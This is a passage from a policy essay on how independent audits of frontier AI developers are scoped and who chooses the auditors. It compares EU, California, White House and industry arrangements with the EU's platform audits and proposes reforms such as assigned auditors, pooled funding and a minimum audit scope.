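They disagree mainly about who decides when assessors are brought in. In the Forum's account, developers bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near or past the threshold might also benefit from independent methods. But the evidence that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests badly underestimate how dangerous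 the model is, the developer will choose the kind of review least likely to reveal the error.

The Forum also wants assessors to receive only "the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights. This makes sense as a defense against theft but works less well for finding omissions, because an auditor who receives only what it needs to answer the agreed questions is unlikely to discover that a question was missing.

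### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Many developers had signed it by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. The developer appoints these evaluators and must give them adequate access, information and time. It can go without external evaluation of a risk only if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

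The second exception is realistic, because specialists are scarce. But a developer that offers too little time or insists on restrictive terms may find that nobody qualified wants the job. Regulators should therefore check both whether the developer searched and what it offered.

The Code fixes part of the scope by requiring every signatory to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This requirement would have prevented Anthropic from leaving cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August risk report, a choice that puzzled Mowshowitz. Developers still define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, but they must justify these choices to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers' reports to regulators should also document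 external evaluations in detail.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mentions access through the developer's programming interface and to source code. A draft of more detailed rules also lists model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted in its April comments on the draft. The experts the Commission appoints would not need the developer's invitation and could set a scope the developer had never considered. However, the Commission can't do this for every model, so the evaluators that developers appoint will probably do most of the testing.

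#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer therefore decides whether to hire an auditor, whom to hire and what the auditor examines.

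The law bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such a statement about whether it follows its published framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rule is not limited to public statements, so it probably covers an assurance to an auditor.

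The word "misleading" could cover statements that are literally true. A company that knows about the research team's unmonitored copy might well violate the law by telling an auditor that "the official coding agent has a monitor", provided the danger is serious enough to count as catastrophic. The rule could deter some convenient omissions that a ban on false statements alone would not cover.

But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely vouched for its biological classifiers, as Anthropic might have done in February 2026, could probably rely on this exemption. The exemption is fair, since fining companies for honest mistakes might discourage them from answering auditors at all. But it also means the law does little about errors that nobody at the company has noticed.

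#### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the only one of these arrangements in which the leading American developers specifically promised to hire auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

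The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

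A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor will presumably check. A good auditor could use that month to improve the standards. But the company also writes the standards, so it could choose an auditor that is comfortable with what it plans to write.

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It also carries no penalties for missed deadlines, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord could become much stronger if that board gained the power to set a minimum scope for audits. For now, a company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a reputable firm to answer a very narrow question.

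| | Who sets the scope | Who chooses the auditor | Whose definitions apply | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AEF-1** | The two sides agree on it; the evaluator controls the methods | The developer, by invitation | The evaluator's | The evaluator can disclose it or decline the work |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer's for confirmation; the assessor's for robustness | Nothing, since the report describes members' practices |
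| **EU Code of Practice** | The Code, for four risks; the developer, for much of the rest | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer's, if it can justify them | The Commission can investigate and fine it under the AI Act |
| **California's SB 53** | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The law's for "catastrophic risk"; the developer's for thresholds | Nothing, unless it breaks its own framework or misleads |
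| **White House accord** | Apparently the developer | The developer | The developer's internal standards | No penalty |

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits but lets the audited company hire the auditor. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

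The auditor has considerable legal protection. The platform must provide access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not unduly influence the work. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. Platforms that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If the auditor criticizes a platform, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about each recommendation or why it won't act. It must publish the audit report and its response, but can remove confidential information from the public versions.

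The law also requires the audit to cover all of the platform's main duties under the Act, including its duty to assess risks such as illegal content, harm to elections and harm to children. A platform can't choose to have only its advertising records audited.

But many of these duties depend on words such as "timely", "diligent" and "proportionate", and an auditor can't measure compliance until someone defines them. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticize these benchmarks and still find that the platform complied, in which case the conclusion is "positive with comments".

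In a number of the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, the auditor listed the platform's own definitions of vague terms and tested compliance against those definitions. This can make a demanding duty much easier to meet. If a platform defines a timely reply to a complaint as one within ten days, an auditor can confirm that nearly all replies met the target without asking whether ten days is too slow. Publishing the definitions at least lets readers object to them.

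Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had good reason to be cautious, but readers got no outside opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the EU's Digital Services Act was still a proposal, that auditors who depend on very large platforms for income might be captured by those platforms. Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that rules of this kind push platforms toward whatever they can standardize and count. The first audit reports support Keller's argument more clearly than the warning about capture. Several auditors gave their clients an overall negative opinion, which a firm that only wanted to please its clients would have avoided, although a single failed duty is enough for a negative result.

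A similar law for AI would probably have similar results. If developers had a legal duty to monitor all their coding agents "adequately", the research team's copy would fall within the audit. But the developer might define adequate monitoring as reading 1% of sessions, and the auditor might then confirm that the developer read 1%. To prevent this, the law could require an auditor that disagrees with the developer's definition to also publish the result under its own.

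### Assignment, pooled funding and minimum scope

A public body could assign auditors to developers, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment was one of four changes that together made auditors much more truthful. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI because so few people are qualified. If only two teams can properly assess a model's biological abilities, a developer has a 50% chance of being assigned the one it would have chosen. The public body would also need enough expertise to judge who is qualified, and could come under political pressure to choose auditors that suit the government.

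Developers would reasonably object to showing their secrets to strangers. The public body could let a developer reject an individual auditor for a stated security reason or a conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement. Changing auditors often would also waste money, since each new one has to learn how the company works. A multi-year appointment that the developer can't end early would probably be a better compromise than a new auditor every year.

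Pooled funding separates the auditor's income from the client's approval. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that one AAL-2 audit a year for each of the six companies in the White House accord would cost upwards of $6 million in total, which is very little for companies of this size.

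A pool would also help with a problem that ordinary fee limits can't solve. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm that audited all six companies for equal fees, and had no other work, would get nearly 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it.

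Who spends the pool also matters. If the companies' own association chose the assessors, no single company could punish a harsh one, but the industry could still avoid assessors that all its members disliked. Brundage and colleagues mention other sources of money, such as regulators, business customers and insurers, but don't yet recommend any one of them. Insurers have good reason to want accurate estimates, because they pay if an auditor underestimates a danger. However, an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has less reason to fund a search for disasters that would cause far larger losses.

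Pooling also wouldn't protect an auditor that depends on a developer for access. METR already takes no money from developers, yet it softened its pilot report slightly to preserve good relations with them.

A fixed minimum scope for audits would be the cheapest of these changes and would not need a new institution to pay or assign auditors. For coding agents, a rule could require the audit to cover every copy that can edit research code, including experimental and employee-only copies. The developer could not then exclude the research team by calling its copy an experiment, but it could still fail to mention the team.

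A minimum scope, or list of required subjects, may soon be out of date because AI changes within months, and auditors who compete on price have little reason to go beyond it. The law could reduce this problem by reserving some of the auditor's time, perhaps a fifth, for questions the auditor chooses. In the earlier worked example, even a modest search outside the description made up for a large omission.

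A minimum scope should probably come first, because it addresses omissions directly and doesn't depend on a large supply of auditors. Pooled funding would help most with commercial firms, and having a public body assign auditors would become more useful as more firms qualify. All three need a legal right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act. Without it, a developer could refuse to admit an assigned auditor, even if a common fund had paid for the work.
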